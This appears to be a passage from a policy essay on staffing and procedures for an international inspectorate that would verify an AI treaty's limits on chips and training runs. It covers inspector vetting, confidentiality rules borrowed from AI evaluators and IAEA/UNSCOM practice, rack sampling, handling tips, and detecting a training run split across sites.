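At the entrance, guards search the inspectors and keep their phones and laptops in a store that neither side can open alone. The search is meant to stop an inspector from leaving with a copy of the model weights, but it also gives the operators time to halt a forbidden training run. Moving chips takes longer than halting a run, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides monitor the entrances, so they would see trucks leaving. The inspectors should bring their own computers, which the host examines first. OpenAI provides the devices that Transluce uses on site, but a cheating host could use such devices to watch what the inspectors looked up.

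The pair counting chips sees the machines but no job names or customer records, so neither inspector learns which racks do military work. If each rack holds 72 chips, the building has about 1,390 racks, and the pair opens 60 at random. If the operator has emptied 5% of the racks, the chance that the pair opens none of them is about 5% (0.95⁶⁰). If the operator has emptied only five racks, that chance is about 80%, and the missing 360 chips are far more than the treaty draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. The pair also compares the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, a check that Baker and colleagues borrow from the IAEA, but none of these checks shows what the chips are computing.

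The analysts work in another room, using records of chip usage that give codenames for customers and projects. Where possible, sealed equipment gives them yes-or-no answers instead. They learn how busy the chips were but not who was using them. The host might give them records that are consistent but false, and because the analysts never enter the chip hall, they would not notice if machines listed as idle were running hot. The team leader therefore has to compare the records with the chip count and the power meters.

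The interviewers keep to written questions, because experts talking freely could accidentally reveal a training method. The inspectorate could also send skilled interviewers who have never trained a large model. They would be less likely to understand a valuable idea well enough to take it with them, but also less likely to recognise a false answer.

A host can hide a great deal if it chooses which employees inspectors talk to. According to NPR, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A cheating government would use such rules to silence informants. An inspectorate should be able to meet employees alone and use what they say as grounds for further checks,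 even if it never publishes their statements.

Before the team leaves, an official from the host and a confidentiality officer from the inspectorate go through the inspectors' numbered notebooks. This keeps inspectors from leaving with, for example, a sketch of the computer network. But the host learns what the inspectors noticed and can prepare an explanation, as Iran reportedly did using stolen IAEA documents. The host might also object to the most incriminating page. The inspectorate could adopt Apollo's rule that a finding can't be removed just because it is unfavourable, and leave disputed pages on site, sealed by both sides, until a panel decides.

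The report to member governments contains only findings from an agreed list, such as whether the chip count matched the declaration and whether the host refused access to any room. Governments get no floor plans or customer names. The list would not cover a violation that nobody foresaw, so it needs an entry for "unable to determine" and another for an unexpected matter that requires a second visit.

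Finally, the inspectorate debriefs each pair separately before anyone goes home. It collects their papers and asks whether the host or any other government has approached them. This would replace debriefings like those UNSCOM's teams had in Bahrain, though an inspector could still talk to an intelligence service later. Separate debriefings could cause the inspectorate to miss a violation, because one pair might hear an odd remark from an engineer while another sees an empty rack, and the remark may mean nothing until someone connects the two. The team leader therefore has to read all three pairs' accounts.

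### Who approves the inspectors

OpenAI reviews and approves every Transluce employee it admits, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for a company protecting its secrets, but a state that planned to cheat could use the same power to exclude the inspectors most likely to catch it.

If the inspectorate alone approved its staff, it could keep those experts. But it could check little of their backgrounds by itself, and a host with no say could reasonably refuse to trust them. Giving the inspectorate, the host and the requesting country a veto each, as the treaty draft does for challenge inspections, shrinks the pool. If each independently rejected 30% of candidates, about 34 of every 100 would be left.

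The best compromise is probably for the inspectorate and the host both to vet a general list of inspectors once a year, with a limit on how many names the host can reject without giving reasons. The host could then exclude someone it suspected of spying, but it could not wait until a team was named and then reject the only expert on the host's chips.

### Rivals on the team and their next jobs

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Many of them presumably work for the companies an inspectorate would visit. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An inspectorate would need to extend this rule to equity in competitors, because an engineer with shares in a rival company could profit from what she saw.

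Banning everyone with such ties would leave few experts. An engineer from a rival laboratory could still help write interview questions at headquarters without entering any site. Checking training methods is riskier. The draft treaty would have inspectors confirm that permitted training runs use only approved methods, which requires reading the material a competitor would most like to see. The inspectorate's career staff should do that work.

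Officials from rival governments could serve openly in pairs. An American and a Chinese inspector could watch each other in a French data centre, but each might still report on France to their own government. Such pairs therefore make more sense in American and Chinese data centres, where both governments have secrets to protect.

OpenAI's rules for its assessors include "cool off periods". How long an inspector should wait before joining an AI company depends on how quickly secrets lose their value. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a secret method that cut it to a third would equal about a year of ordinary progress, and one that cut it to a ninth would equal about two. A ban of one or two years would therefore remove much of an inspector's advantage.

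But if the agreement slowed AI research, as this draft is meant to, old secrets would stay valuable for longer. Inspectors would then need a longer ban, while companies that had stopped making their own discoveries would have more reason to hire them.

### Using tips without repaying them

An AI inspectorate would need tips from governments about hidden data centres. Under a one-way rule like UNMOVIC's, it would share no information in return, but a government can still learn something by watching where the inspectors go next.

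The inspectorate can make this harder by mixing visits based on tips with visits to sites chosen at random. If only two of every ten visits follow a tip, an outsider who sees a team arrive has little reason to think that someone informed on the site. The government that sent the tip still knows which site it named. The inspectorate could make that government less certain that its tip prompted the visit by waiting a random number of weeks before acting, though a cheat might use the delay to move its chips.

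Officials who receive tips should also answer every question about tips in the same way. METR warns its staff that even confirming they have no access to something can reveal information. Similarly, if an official denies having a tip about one site but declines to comment on another, the caller learns which site is under suspicion.

A government might also invent a tip to get inspectors into a rival's most sensitive building. The inspectorate should compare each tip with other evidence, such as satellite pictures or records of chip sales. It could also limit how many challenge inspections each country can request in a year. If all members receive the same short report at the same time, the accuser learns no more from the visit than the other members.

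The official who handles tips could ask whoever supplied a tip to clarify it, as at UNMOVIC, but a second staff member should attend those conversations and keep a record for the inspectorate's own auditors.

### What divided inspectors could miss

The strongest argument against dividing staff so strictly is that cheating may be visible only to someone who sees several sites. Under the draft treaty, a country could declare four training runs at four data centres, each using 4 × 10²³ calculations. Each run is below the limit, so four teams could honestly report that they found no violation. If the four are parts of a single run, that run uses 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which the treaty forbids. UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's biological programme by combining records from different places.

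One answer is to have software make the comparison. Each site could report its projects under codes that stay the same across the country, and the software could add up the calculations for each code. This would catch carelessness more easily than fraud, because a cheat would give the four parts different codes. But the parts of a divided run have to exchange data, so inspectors could look for unusually large data links between the sites.

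Software finds only the patterns it is programmed to detect, so the inspectorate would also need a small office of career analysts who receive coded results from every site but carry out no inspections. They could see, for example, that four runs started in the same week without knowing which company owned the buildings. If they found something suspicious, two senior officials could jointly approve decoding the names.

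METR's compartments are only a partial guide here. A team evaluating one AI model can often answer its question without seeing another team's results, but inspectors looking for a hidden training run need to combine what their teams find.

The analysts' office would be the most valuable place in the inspectorate for a spy. The inspectorate could log every file its analysts open and give each reader a slightly different copy of the most sensitive papers, so that it could trace a leaked page to its source. These measures would mostly help catch a spy after the damage was done. Replacing the data centres' names with codes would not protect the secrets for long, since an analyst who knew the size of each centre could probably work out which was which.
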